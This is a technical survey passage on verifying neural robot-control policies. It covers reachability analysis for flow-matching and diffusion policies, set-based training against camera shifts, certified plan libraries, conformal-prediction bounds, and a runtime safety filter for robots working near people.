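The random models have at most ten neurons per layer. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that extra state variables increased computation time far more than extra inputs or outputs did. The time also varied by tool: JuliaReach took 36 seconds for the pole on a cart, while Flow* exceeded the two-hour limit on every nonlinear equation.

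The digit classifier shows that a large number of state variables is not a problem in itself. Its equation is linear, so the end state is an affine function of the starting state and the set can be propagated without relaxation. Verification succeeded for all 50 test images with changes of up to two grey levels in every pixel. A policy can't use a linear equation for sampling, because it would turn Gaussian noise into Gaussian actions with a single peak, which can't represent a choice between left and right.

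Even a tight result for the differential equation wouldn't directly apply to a robot, because the robot takes a few Euler steps instead of following the exact solution. For five inputs to π0.5, Rautela found that four to nine steps kept the final result within 5% of a very accurate solution. Staying within 2% took 27 to 39 steps, and staying within 1% took 87 to 112, while the default is ten. A proof would have to either add a guaranteed bound on the error from the Euler steps or analyse the ten steps directly. The second approach analyses the exact computation the robot runs and needs no differential equation solver.

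*Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) reduces the work for neural differential equations by analyzing only the boundary of the starting set. Two solutions of such an equation never meet, so the boundary of the starting set becomes the boundary of the final set, and the interior stays inside. If the safe set has no holes and contains the whole final boundary, it also contains the interior.

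For a two-dimensional spiral, Liang and colleagues divided the boundary into 16 pieces and proved the property in 221 seconds. Analyzing the full set took 49 pieces and 671 seconds. They also computed sets for the 12-dimensional pole on a cart, starting from an uncertainty of 0.001 in each variable.

For a diffusion policy, the gain would probably disappear. A box in d dimensions has 2d faces. If the analysis cuts every edge into m pieces, the full box has mᵈ pieces and the faces together have 2d·mᵈ⁻¹, so the boundary has fewer pieces only when m is greater than 2d. In two dimensions, five pieces per edge are enough. With 32 noise numbers, it would take more than 64 pieces per edge, which makes far too many pieces in total for any computer. An obstacle between two safe routes can also create the kind of hole that the method does not allow in the safe set. An Euler step can merge different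 states, as the last step does in the example with a single sensible action, so the boundary argument may not hold for the sampler that the robot runs.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published sound reachability result for an unmodified diffusion or flow-matching robot policy. Some titles are misleading. For example, *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses a diffusion model to estimate another system's reachable sets, with a statistical guarantee, rather than verifying a policy.

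The nearest result is in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026). Huang, Zhang and colleagues propagated sets through a flow-matching policy that they had altered for the purpose. They replaced its activation functions and normalisation, left the vision encoder out of the set calculation, and used a single Euler step. Their flow starts from a compressed version of the camera image instead of random noise, which removes the problem of unbounded noise.

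## A flow-matching manipulation policy built for set propagation

Huang and colleagues altered a flow-matching policy for set propagation. The policy controls a simulated robot arm using two cameras, one fixed beside the scene and one on the wrist. A fixed camera can drift when its mount slips or its parts warm up, and the policy may then respond differently to the same scene. The group wanted to know how much a small shift in the fixed camera can change the robot's commands.

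Ideally, a camera shift would not change the policy's commands, because they are movements of the gripper relative to the robot's base, and the right movement does not depend on where the camera is. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) explicitly assumes this, though the assumption fails for policies that express actions in camera coordinates. In practice, camera changes can greatly reduce a policy's success rate. When Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the fixed camera's pose and field of view in *LIBERO-Plus*, the success rate of the flow-matching policy π0 fell from 94% to 16%. Huang and colleagues consider camera shifts of at most 1° around each of three axes and 1 mm along each.

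### Three design choices

Even these shifts are large for a tool that must bound the outputs of an entire vision network. A benchmark in the 2025 verification competition, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, uses camera movements of around 0.01 mm or 0.00025° on image classifiers with four or six convolutional layers. Huang and colleagues therefore propagate sets only through the last part of the policy.

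The first design choice was to freeze the visual encoder, a ResNet18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) pretrained to classify photographs. It turns each of the two images into 512 numbers. Because its weights stay fixed during set-based training, measurements of how its output changes when the camera shifts remain valid afterwards.

The second choice was a narrow interface, a linear map that compresses the 1,024 numbers from the two images into 32. The group trained this map on images rotated by up to 5° and moved by up to 8 pixels, so that these changes would have little effect on the 32 numbers. They measured the remaining effect by comparing original and shifted views of 180 held-out states. The 95% bound on the largest change in any of the 32 numbers was 0.240 in standardised units. The input set for the analysis is a box in which each number can vary by up to 0.240 in either direction.

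The policy also needed the narrow interface to perform its task reliably. When the group applied set-based training directly to the 1,024 numbers, the computed sets shrank to the requested size, but the best version completed the task in only about half of its attempts. With stricter size targets, the success rate was zero.

The third choice was a small denoiser. In *VITA*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed a flow-matching policy that starts from a compressed image instead of random noise. The start and end of a flow must have the same number of coordinates, so they trained one network to expand action chunks to the size of the image representation and another to convert them back. Since the flow starts from the image, the policy doesn't have to feed the image into every step, and a multilayer perceptron (a feedforward network of fully connected layers) can compute the velocity.

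The analysis therefore involves no attention. The policy is also deterministic because it uses no random noise, so it can't choose at random whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante et al., 2026) cites earlier work that found few such choices in robot datasets, even in Push-T.

Huang and colleagues replaced the smooth GeLU activations in this design with ReLUs and layer normalisation with batch normalisation. The part they analyse works as follows:

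1. An affine map turns the 32 image numbers, eight numbers for the arm's own state and 16 for the task into a vector of 512 coordinates.
2. The flow updates this vector, using a velocity network with two to four layers of 512 or 1,024 neurons.
3. A small ReLU decoder turns the result into a chunk of ten actions with seven numbers each: three for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

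The reported policies use a single Euler step, so the flow reduces to x + v(x), a feedforward network whose input is added to its output. The experiments therefore don't test how sets grow over repeated steps.

A single step may be enough for much larger policies too. Sujit and colleagues compared one step with the usual four to ten in six flow-matching policies built on pretrained vision-language models. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, the 3.3-billion-parameter π0.5 succeeded in 94.4% of attempts with either one or ten steps. A 211-million-parameter transformer that they trained for comparison fell from 68.4% to 53.8% with one step. Using one step in π0.5 means a verifier has to analyse one copy of the network instead of ten, but that copy still contains attention and takes random noise as input.

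### Sharing coefficients between state and velocity

The method itself allows any number of steps K. Suppose that before a step, a zonotope contains every possible state x, with

x = c + Gβ,

where the columns of G are the generators and β lists their coefficients. Passing this zonotope through the velocity network gives

v = c_v + G_v β′.

The list β′ begins with the same coefficients as β and continues with a new one for each ReLU that needs a relaxation. After the Euler step, the state is

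x + v/K = (c + c_v/K) + ([G 0] + G_v/K) β′,

where [G 0] is G with a column of zeros for each new coefficient. The generators are added with their signs, so parts of the state and the velocity that pull in opposite directions cancel. In the earlier example with velocity −x, x = wε gives x + 0.1v = 0.9wε, which is exactly the true set.

Huang and colleagues proved that the new zonotope contains every state the step can produce. Each true state corresponds to some β, and the enclosure of the velocity network guarantees a β′ that extends this β and gives the true velocity. Substituting β′ into the last formula gives the true next state. Repeating the argument for all K steps and the decoder shows, without sampling, that the final zonotope contains every action chunk the analysed part can produce from the input box.

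Sharing matters even with one step, because x still appears both on its own and inside v(x).

### Training with a width penalty

Set-based training, as Koller, Ladner and Althoff introduced it in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024), computes a different gradient for each possible output, pointing towards the centre of the output set, so that each update makes the set smaller. Huang and colleagues use a simpler penalty based on the width of the final zonotope,

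ρ = (1/ν) · maxⱼ sⱼ (|Gⱼ₁| + |Gⱼ₂| + …).

Here Gⱼₖ is the effect of generator k on output j, so the sum in brackets is half the width of that output's computed range. The factor sⱼ converts it into the units of the robot's commands, and ν is the length of the normal action chunk as a vector. The training loss is

imitation loss + λ · max(ρ̄ − r, 0),

where ρ̄ is the average width over a small batch and r is the target width. The imitation loss keeps the policy close to the demonstrations. Without it, the easiest way to reach a width of zero would be to command the same movement whatever the camera shows.

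The weight λ starts at zero and changes after every update by 0.01(ρ̄ − r), staying between 0 and 100. It therefore rises while the sets are wider than the target and falls once they are narrower. Each update uses 192 examples for imitation and two for the set calculation. Training one policy took about 14 minutes on a single data-centre GPU.

The penalty can shrink the computed set by making the network less sensitive to its inputs or by making it easier to bound, for example because more of its ReLUs receive inputs of fixed sign. Only the reduced sensitivity makes the robot's behaviour more stable.

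### From sampled camera shifts to a radius

The figure that Huang and colleagues report as their main result comes from a separate calculation, split conformal prediction. It uses 200 starting arrangements of the scene. For each one, the group stored 16 states from runs of two reference policies and drew one random camera shift, with all six coordinates uniform within their limits. They then computed the deviation score

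S = max |A(shifted view) − A(normal view)|,

where A is a number in the action chunk and the maximum covers all 16 states, all ten actions and the six numbers for translation and rotation. The score leaves out the gripper command, which works almost like a switch.

To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − α, sort the n calibration scores and take the k-th smallest, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

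and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration rollouts and 90% coverage, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the bound is the 90th smallest score. A new score from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than that bound. The argument needs no assumption about the network or the shape of the distribution.

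For 200 scores and 99% coverage, k is 199, so the reported radius is the second-largest score and depends on a few extreme cases.

The 99% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over new rollouts. For one particular sample, the true coverage may be lower. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, use a formula for this. The chance that the true coverage exceeds 1 − α is

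1 − B(1 − α; k, n + 1 − k),

where B is the cumulative beta distribution. For 200 scores and a target of 99%, this gives only about 60%. With 95% confidence, the true coverage is at least about 97.6%. In a check on 100 further starting arrangements, 99% to 100% of the scores were within the radius.

The guarantee covers camera poses drawn at random from the chosen distribution, not every pose within the limits. On a real robot, a camera that has slipped usually stays where it is, so if it ends up in one of the rare bad poses, the robot may exceed the radius in run after run rather than once in a hundred runs. The stated probability also doesn't apply if real cameras drift in a different pattern, such as mostly in one direction.

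The calculation is also open loop. The policy receives a shifted view of each stored state, but the robot doesn't carry out the resulting action.

### Results on LIBERO-10

The main experiment uses one LIBERO-10 task, in which the robot puts a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and closes it. Huang and colleagues continued training the same pretrained policy in four ways, with the same data and training budget, and repeated each with three random seeds. Three of the four serve as controls:

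- Behaviour-only training uses the imitation loss without a penalty.
- Consistency training also penalises differences between the actions for normal and shifted views.
- Adversarial training searches the input box for the point that changes the action most and penalises that change. The search takes 40 gradient steps from each of four random starting points.

The table shows the radius at 99% coverage.

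| Training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.231 | 0.181 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| Consistency | 0.220 | 0.201 | 0.186 | 0.201 |
| Adversarial | 0.173* | 0.138 | 0.114 | 0.138 |
| Set-based | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.077 | 0.111 |

\* This policy missed the required success rate of 85%.

Set-based training gave the smallest radius for every seed, reducing it by a median factor of 2.09 compared with behaviour-only training. The two methods ranked in the same order at 90% and 95% coverage.

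LIBERO's controller clips each command to between −1 and 1, where 1 means a translation of 5 cm or a rotation of 0.5 radians, according to *FreeSpeed* (2026). The documentation of robosuite, the simulation software LIBERO is built on, gives the same default settings. The drop in the median radius from 0.191 to 0.111 is therefore a drop from 9.6 to 5.6 mm of translation per action, or from 5.5° to 3.2° of rotation. If all ten actions in a chunk were off by the full 5.6 mm in the same direction, the commanded position would be off by 5.6 cm.

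The policies with set-based training completed the task in 88% to 94% of attempts with the normal camera and 86% to 94% with shifted ones. The group had also used these attempts to select the checkpoints, so they repeated the test with new starting arrangements. The policies then succeeded in 86% to 88% of attempts with the normal camera and 92% to 98% with shifted ones. Shifts of this size therefore seem to do little harm to task success. The smaller radius did not visibly improve the results, since the consistency-trained policies succeeded about as often with a radius almost twice as large.

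Better training images can provide part of the improvement without set-based training. In a separate comparison, policies trained on artificially rotated and moved images had an average radius of 0.301, while policies trained on images from shifted cameras had an average radius of 0.171. Adding set-based training reduced these radii to 0.117 and 0.101. Set-based training therefore helped less when the images already contained the right kind of disturbance, but it still reduced the average radius by a factor of 1.7.

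The results on all ten tasks are less favourable. This test used one seed per task and the artificially moved images. Set-based training reduced the radius on nine tasks but raised it on the drawer task, from 0.250 to 0.293. The median reduction over all ten was a factor of 2.03. Average success fell from 67% to 59% with the normal camera and from 67% to 60% with shifted ones. The radius fell most, from 0.430 to 0.084, on the task of putting soup and cream cheese in a basket, where success with the normal camera fell from 78% to 48%.

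Huang and colleagues count a policy as capable if it succeeds at least 85% of the time under both conditions. Set-based training produced capable policies for three tasks, and the baseline did so for one. Neither method did for the other seven. A small radius is easier to interpret when the policy is capable, since a policy that has stopped using the camera images may also have a small radius.

Larger velocity networks had smaller radii on the drawer task: 0.105 for the smallest, 0.060 for the middle one and 0.034 for the largest. This is surprising because the method's sets get looser as networks grow. However, size may not be the cause, since the group also used a different width target for the smallest network and selected the checkpoints separately.

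### How much the sets contribute

The reported radius comes entirely from sampling. Calculating it requires only the policy's actions for normal and shifted views, so an engineer could calibrate an unmodified transformer policy the same way. Huang and colleagues call the bound from the sets a surrogate and the calibrated radius their primary result. Kaulen and colleagues report that the statistical mode of the NNV tool in the 2025 competition also relies on conformal prediction.

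The bound from the sets is too loose to tightly constrain the robot's movements. At 99% coverage, it limits the deviation to 1.57, 2.60 and 2.15 for the three set-trained policies. Two commands between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so the last two bounds exclude nothing the controller could carry out. For the control policies, the bounds are between 317 and 1,030.

Even these bounds depend on sampling, because no proof limits how far a camera shift can move the 32 image numbers. The input box came from measurements on individual states. When the group tested whole starting arrangements, all 16 states stayed inside the box in 76% to 100% of cases, depending on the seed. Another bound used a separate box for each state, just large enough to contain the measured change. It held in every test, but its values of 1.19 to 3.29 were no more useful.

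Training with the sets did make a difference. The next table compares behaviour-only and set-based training on three measures, with ranges over the three seeds. The attack uses gradients to search for the point in the input box that changes the action most, with 50 random starts of 100 steps each.

| Measure | Behaviour only | Set-based | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width of the computed set | 321–691 | 1.7–3.3 | 185–260 times |
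| Largest deviation found by the attack | 0.62–0.76 | 0.10–0.19 | 4–6 times |
| Radius for sampled camera shifts | 0.18–0.23 | 0.08–0.11 | 1.6–2.5 times |

Set-based training shrank the computed set far more than it reduced the deviations found by the attack or in the camera samples. Most of the set's reduction probably came from making the network easier to bound, and the rest from making it less sensitive. After training, the computed half-width was still typically 16 to 17 times the largest deviation the attack found, and the true worst case lies between the two.

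Adversarial training is the most informative control because it uses the same box and the same rule for adjusting the penalty as set-based training. Its policies had attack deviations of 0.26 to 0.45, about two and a half times those after set-based training, even though they were trained against this kind of deviation. Adversarial training searches for single bad points and can miss others, whereas the width penalty in set-based training acts on the whole box. The comparison supports set-based training as a way to make a policy more stable, at least on one task with three seeds.

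Huang and colleagues say the missing step towards a full guarantee is a deterministic link from camera poses to the 32 numbers. To provide it, a tool would have to bound every image the camera could produce within the limits and pass that set through the ResNet18. Even if the resulting box were the same size as the current one, the final bound for two of the three policies would still allow any change of command that the controller can execute.

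## Verifying a small network in place of a large one

Huang and colleagues rebuilt their policy so that they could propagate sets through part of it. Another approach leaves the large network out of the set calculation. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) uses a large network to plan and a small one to steer, and verifies only the steering. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) leaves the large network in control of the robot, verifies small networks that imitate it, and adds a statistical estimate of the imitation error.

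### Following a fixed plan

SaGe-MP (short for "safe generative motion planning"), a method by Nath and colleagues, applies to planners rather than policies. A planner outputs a list of states for the robot to pass through, and a separate controller computes the motor commands. The planner can be a diffusion or flow-matching model, a neural ODE, or a vision-language model that receives a picture of the scene and a written instruction. Such models often have millions of parameters, and the robot may be physically unable to follow their plans exactly, for example because a turn is too sharp.

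The planner outputs a plan as a list of numbers. The analysis holds these numbers fixed, so it doesn't have to bound attention, denoising steps or random noise. The left-right problem also disappears, because each plan passes the obstacle on only one side.

What remains is a small tracking controller. At step k, it receives the differences between the current state xₖ and the next h states in the plan,

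eₖ = (pₖ₊₁ − xₖ, pₖ₊₂ − xₖ, …, pₖ₊ₕ − xₖ),

and outputs a command. The tracker only corrects deviations and leaves the choice of route to the planner, so it can be tiny. It has at most 100 neurons, and most of the experiments use two hidden layers of eight. Training simulates several steps of motion and adjusts the weights to keep the robot close to the plan, with penalties for exceeding the limits on states and commands. This requires a differentiable model of the robot's motion. The same tracker can follow many different plans.

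With f as the law of motion, π as the tracker and wₖ as a disturbance such as a gust of wind, each step computes

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(eₖ), wₖ).

Nath and colleagues join all the steps into one function, or computational graph, whose inputs are the starting state and every disturbance. The auto_LiRPA software library then uses linear bound propagation to compute a box of possible states for each step. If every box avoids the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal region, the robot reaches the goal safely from every starting state in the set, for any disturbances within their limits.

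Cai and colleagues used the same idea for the braking system but could join only three steps. SaGe-MP joins 100.

The calculation works only when the network in the loop is small. Larger trackers followed the plans more closely, but their computed reachable sets were larger. When the group directly analysed a neural ODE planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed set grew without limit, although the simulated runs stayed bounded.

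### A library of certified plans

With only one certified plan, the robot would take the same route every time. The group therefore builds a library:

1. Sample a plan from the planner, and discard it if it hits an obstacle or misses the goal.
2. Compute the reachable set for tracking this plan from all the starting states. Discard the plan if the set touches an obstacle or extends beyond the goal region at the end.
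3. Store the plan with its reachable set, and repeat until the library is large enough.

At run time, the planner produces a new plan from the robot's measured starting state, but the robot instead follows the stored plan with the smallest sum of squared distances from the new one. If the new plan goes left, the robot takes a certified route on the left, provided the library has one.

A theorem gives the number of samples needed for the library to imitate the planner well. Let p be the probability that the planner draws a plan very close to the new one. The chance that none of C independent draws was close is (1 − p)ᶜ, which is at most e⁻ᵖᶜ. To keep this chance below α, it is enough to draw

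C ≥ ln(1/α)/p

plans. "Very close" means within a distance of ε/L, where ε is the acceptable difference between the robot's paths and L limits how strongly a change in the plan can change the path. The theorem assumes that there are no random disturbances and that the tracker can follow every plan within this distance safely.

For p = 1% and α = 5%, the formula gives 300 draws, or about ten hours at two minutes per reachable set. But p can be far smaller. If plans vary in five independent ways, halving ε divides p by about 32. In the experiments, small libraries captured the main alternatives. A diffusion planner for a quadcopter produced routes above and below an obstacle, and a library of two plans imitated it well. The error fell as the library grew to five.

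### Experiments with SaGe-MP

Each proof in the table covers 100 steps. The last two columns show how far each position coordinate may be from its nominal starting value, and how long the calculation took.

| System | Model of motion | Planner | Duration | Starting range | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | Equations | Neural ODE | 10 s | ±1.5 | 101 s |
| Unicycle | Learned network | Neural ODE | 10 s | ±1.5 | 52 s |
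| Planar quadcopter, 6 state variables | Equations | Diffusion, flow matching, neural ODE | 5 s | ±0.15 | 123 s |
| Planar quadcopter, 6 state variables | Learned network | Neural ODE | 5 s | ±0.05 | 60 s |
| Quadcopter, 12 state variables | Equations | Diffusion | 5 s | ±0.1 | 2,153 s |

The 12-variable quadcopter flies around a sphere with a radius of 1 metre in a 5-metre cube. Only its three position coordinates are uncertain at the start, while its speed, orientation and rotation are known exactly. In the competition's quadrotor task, six variables could each be off by 0.4. However, SaGe-MP allows for a new disturbance at every step, which the competition task does not.

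To measure how much the method improves safety, Nath and colleagues sampled 126 plans for the planar quadcopter from a diffusion planner. The quadcopter stayed safe on 78.5% of them without feedback and on 94.4% with the tracker. For 108 plans from a flow-matching planner, the tracker raised the rate from 68.5% to 81.5%. A unicycle using the tracker stayed safe on only 16% of 50 plans from the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

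The group compares these rates with 100% for certified plans. Part of the difference comes from selection, because the library contains only plans that passed the check. The other rates include every plan. The improvement from the tracker alone is the difference between the first two rates for each planner.

Another comparison used a learned safety filter, a network trained to override commands that look dangerous. It kept the unicycle safe in 46.4% of 1,000 runs, because its training enforces the safety condition only at sampled states. For one quadcopter plan, a million random runs produced seven collisions. The computed set overlapped the obstacle, so SaGe-MP would have rejected the plan immediately, although slack in the set can cause such an overlap even when no collision is possible.

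The hardware tests used a wheeled robot and plans that Gemini produced from a picture of the scene. The robot had to avoid every item of food and drink in one test, and drive over a burger while avoiding everything else in the other. The tracker had been trained only on plans from a neural ODE, but the robot stayed within the computed sets in both tests. These were demonstrations, so they provide no failure rate.

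### What the proofs leave out

SaGe-MP proves that, under the motion model, the robot tracks the stored plans safely from the given starting states for the given number of steps. The proof does not cover new plans from the planner, even those almost identical to a stored one, so the robot follows the stored plan instead. When the motion model is a learned network, the proof applies to the physical robot only if the disturbance limits also cover the model's errors. The analysis also assumes that the robot measures its state exactly and that the obstacle positions are known.

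This arguably gives up much of what makes a large model useful. A typical diffusion policy replans after eight actions, so it can respond when an object moves or a person steps in the way. In SaGe-MP, the large model has no further influence once the robot has chosen a stored plan. For the next 100 steps, only the tracker reacts, and only to deviations from that plan.

Nath and colleagues answer that the planner still shapes the behaviour, because it proposed every plan in the library and its new plan determines which stored plan the robot follows. As the library grows, the robot's path approaches the one it would have taken by tracking the new plan directly, as long as that plan is safe to track. The reachable sets depend only on the plan, the tracker and the motion, so they remain valid when obstacles move. In one test, checking a grid of stored sets against new obstacles took 0.12 seconds.

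This is a good solution when the task stays the same and the obstacles change only slightly, but it is less convincing for new instructions. A library built for avoiding the burger contains no route across it, and certifying a new plan takes 1 to 36 minutes. The selection rule also sets no limit on how far the closest stored plan can be from the new one, so the robot may carry out a plan that is safe but doesn't follow the instruction. The group lists faster computation for changing environments as future work.

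### Faster sets with a statistical guarantee

Much of the time and slack in SaGe-MP comes from nonlinear functions. Each step applies the tracker and the law of motion, so T steps require bounds on 2T nonlinear functions. Nath, Yin and Chou (2026), in *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, reduce this number to two. Their method, ScaRe-Kro, trains an encoder that turns the state into a vector z whose motion is approximately linear,

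zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ + Buₜ,

where A and B are learned matrices and uₜ is the command. The tracker is linear in z as well, so only the encoder and the decoder that turns z back into a state need relaxations, however many steps there are.

The linear model is an approximation, so a proof about it doesn't cover the true system. The group compares the two in 100 runs with random plans and starting states, uses conformal prediction to bound the largest difference, and widens every set by that bound. For the 12-variable quadcopter, the method took 0.68 seconds for 200 steps, while SaGe-MP took 2,153 seconds for 100 steps and produced larger sets. For a simulated swimmer with 28 state variables, the method took 21 seconds for 400 steps. The swimmer's sets were meant to contain 95% of runs, and they contained 99.5% of the test runs.

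Unlike SaGe-MP, ScaRe-Kro can also cover a new plan if it comes from the same planner under the same conditions as the calibration runs. The stated probability for the quadcopter is 99%. However, with 100 runs the bound is the largest difference observed, and the chance that the true coverage reaches 99% is about 63%. The tests used trajectory optimisers and reinforcement-learning policies as planners, not diffusion or flow-matching models.

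### Imitating an image-based controller

The large controllers in *Bridging Dimensions* read a 64 × 64 image and a velocity and have 10 to 12 convolutional layers. Geng and colleagues approximate each of them with small networks that read the physical state instead of the image and have two layers of 20 neurons. Training a small network to reproduce a large one's outputs is called distillation. The whole procedure has five steps:

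1. Run the large controller from many starting states, record the state and command at each moment, and train a small network to give the same commands.
2. Compute reachable sets for the physical system under the small network.
3. Run both controllers from the same random starting states, and use conformal prediction to bound how much they differ.
4. Enlarge the reachable sets by this bound and check whether they end inside the goal region.
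5. Where the check fails although simulations succeed, retrain. If the controllers differ too much, split the region and train more accurate networks. If the reachable set is too loose, train a smoother network.

Training in step 1 aims for a small imitation error and a small Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constant limits how quickly the output can change with the input, and networks with a large constant tend to produce loose reachable sets. If the gradients for the two aims point in broadly the same direction, the update goes halfway between them. If they conflict, training removes the part of the imitation gradient that would increase the Lipschitz constant and follows the rest.

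Geng and colleagues measure the difference in step 3 in two ways. The trajectory version takes the largest distance between the two systems' states at the same moment and adds it to each finished reachable set. The action version takes the largest difference between the two commands and adds it to the small network's output at every step, so its effect can build up over time.

They tested both versions on three standard control tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and balancing a pole on a cart. They divided the starting states into small cells and counted a cell as safe if all ten simulated runs from it ended in the goal region. The table shows the share of safe cells that each method certified. "Sampling alone" applies conformal prediction directly to the large controller, with the same number of samples.

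| Task | Steps | Sampling alone | Trajectory, one network | Trajectory, several | Action, one network | Action, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 30 | 65.6% | 46.6% | 79.4% | 6.0% | 40.5% |
| Mountain car | 60 | 46.9% | 72.2% | 72.1% | 10.5% | 26.6% |
| Cart-pole | 20 | 67.0% | 72.3% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 72.4% |

The trajectory version with several networks (ten for the mountain car, four for the other tasks) certified more cells than sampling alone on every task. Verification took about six hours per task, for 14,000 to 50,000 cells. At most 3.8% of the certified cells were unsafe in simulation, within the method's target of up to 5%. This worst case came from the trajectory version with one network on the mountain car.

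### What 95% confidence means here

According to the paper's theorems, there is at least a 95% probability that the enlarged set contains everything the large controller can do. The sampling argument supports only the weaker claim that a run from a randomly chosen starting state stays inside the enlarged set with that probability.

This distinction matters when failures are rare. Each region has 60 samples, and the bound is the third-largest difference among them. Suppose the two controllers behave identically from 97% of the starting states but differently from the other 3%. With probability about 73%, at most two of the 60 runs start in that 3%, so the bound is zero. The enlarged set then leaves out the differing runs, even though under the theorem this should happen at most 5% of the time. The claim about a random starting state still holds, because 97% of the runs stay inside the set.

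The method also assumes that the same physical state always produces the same image, which excludes changes in lighting or background. The group tested this assumption by adding random errors to the state before generating the image. For the pendulum, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the certified share from 79.4% to 52.7%, but every certified cell was still safe in simulation.

### Later work on image-based controllers

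*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) applies the statistics to a smaller part of the system. The method assumes that one network estimates the state from camera or lidar data and a separate, known controller uses the estimate. Sampling then has to bound only the estimation error, and reachability analysis covers the rest.

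Bounding this error separately at each time step is wasteful. For the bounds to hold with 95% probability over 60 steps, the simplest method needs each one to hold with about 99.92% probability, which takes at least 1,199 sample runs. The group instead uses a different bound for each region of the state space, because errors often depend on the state. For example, a camera image may blur at high speed. On the mountain car and a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar, this gave much smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary only with time. The approach doesn't directly apply to an end-to-end policy, which has no separate estimate of the state.

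*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* returns to analysing the large controller. Its image generator takes only the physical state as input. On the CARLA braking task and three simpler control tasks, the computed ranges for the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a generator that also uses latent variables. For the cart-pole, splitting the starting set along the variable that most affects the controller's commands gave an undecided share of 8.2%, compared with 21.9% when splitting every variable. The proofs still cover only generated images, and most of the remaining slack comes from the vision part.

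### A certified library or an estimated difference

The methods differ mainly in which network controls the robot. In SaGe-MP, the verified network controls it, so there is no imitation error to estimate. In *Bridging Dimensions*, the robot keeps its original controller and responds to every new image, but the error between that controller and the verified one has to be estimated from samples.

| | SaGe-MP | ScaRe-Kro | *Bridging Dimensions* |
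|---|---|---|---|
| What controls the robot | A small tracker that follows a stored plan | A linear tracker that follows a new plan | The original image-based controller |
| What the sets cover | The tracker and the modelled motion | A learned linear model | A small imitation and the modelled motion |
| What the samples cover | Nothing | Errors of the linear model | Differences between the imitation and the original |
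| Guarantee | All starting states and disturbances in the given sets | 95% or 99% for a random plan and starting state | 95% for a random starting state |

The percentages are averages over all the plans or starting states in the sampling distribution, including those the safety check later rejects. Suppose 1% of runs leave their computed sets and 16% of plans pass the check. In the worst case, all those runs belong to accepted plans, and about 6% of accepted plans could fail. A hard guarantee doesn't have this problem, because it holds for each stored plan separately.

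These papers don't test any of the three methods on robot manipulation. SaGe-MP can work with a planner of any size, including a large transformer, but training the tracker requires a differentiable model of the motion, which is hard to get when a gripper touches objects. *Bridging Dimensions* divides the starting states into regions and samples each one. Dividing each of the cart-pole's four state variables into five gives 625 regions. Twelve variables would give about 244 million, and each region would need 60 runs.

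## Checking a diffusion policy's actions while the robot runs

A safety filter checks each movement just before the robot makes it and doesn't need to analyse the network that proposed it. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a filter for diffusion and flow-matching policies that work next to people. This path-consistent safety filter, PACS, computes reachable sets for the robot arm and for the people and objects moving around it. It takes the policy's action chunk as input, so the set calculation doesn't involve attention or denoising. With PACS, the robot follows the policy's latest chunk for as long as the check succeeds, whereas in SaGe-MP it follows a plan that engineers verified in advance.

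### From an action chunk to a permitted movement

The policy reads camera images and joint angles and outputs a chunk of small joint movements. PACS then works as follows:

1. Add up the movements, starting from the current joint angles, to get a series of waypoints.
2. Compute the fastest trajectory through these waypoints that respects the robot's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).
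3. Take the next short step of this trajectory and add a braking manoeuvre that stops the robot further along the same path.
4. Compute the region the robot could occupy during the step and the braking, and the region each person or moving object could reach in the same time.
5. If the robot's region never overlaps with another one at the same moment, carry out the step. Otherwise, continue with the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

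Steps 3 to 5 can run 1,000 times a second. In the hardware tests, the policy supplied a new chunk about every 0.2 seconds, so that rate allows roughly 200 checks per chunk. After a failed check, the robot resumes its intended movement as soon as a check succeeds.

The sets are much simpler than those for a neural network because they are regions of three-dimensional space. PACS uses a method that Thumm and Althoff (2022) developed in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* for policies that output one goal at a time. The method encloses every robot link and human body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. Two capsules overlap if the distance between their centre lines is no more than the sum of their radii.

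Suppose a gripper moves towards a person's hand at 1 metre per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 0.2 seconds to stop and travels 10 cm in that time, while a hand approaching at 1.6 metres per second travels 32 cm. If the measured hand position is 0.02 seconds old and may be off by 1 cm, the gap must be at least 46 cm. At half the speed, the gripper stops in half the time and the required gap falls to 23 cm. The robot can therefore often slow down and keep working near a person.

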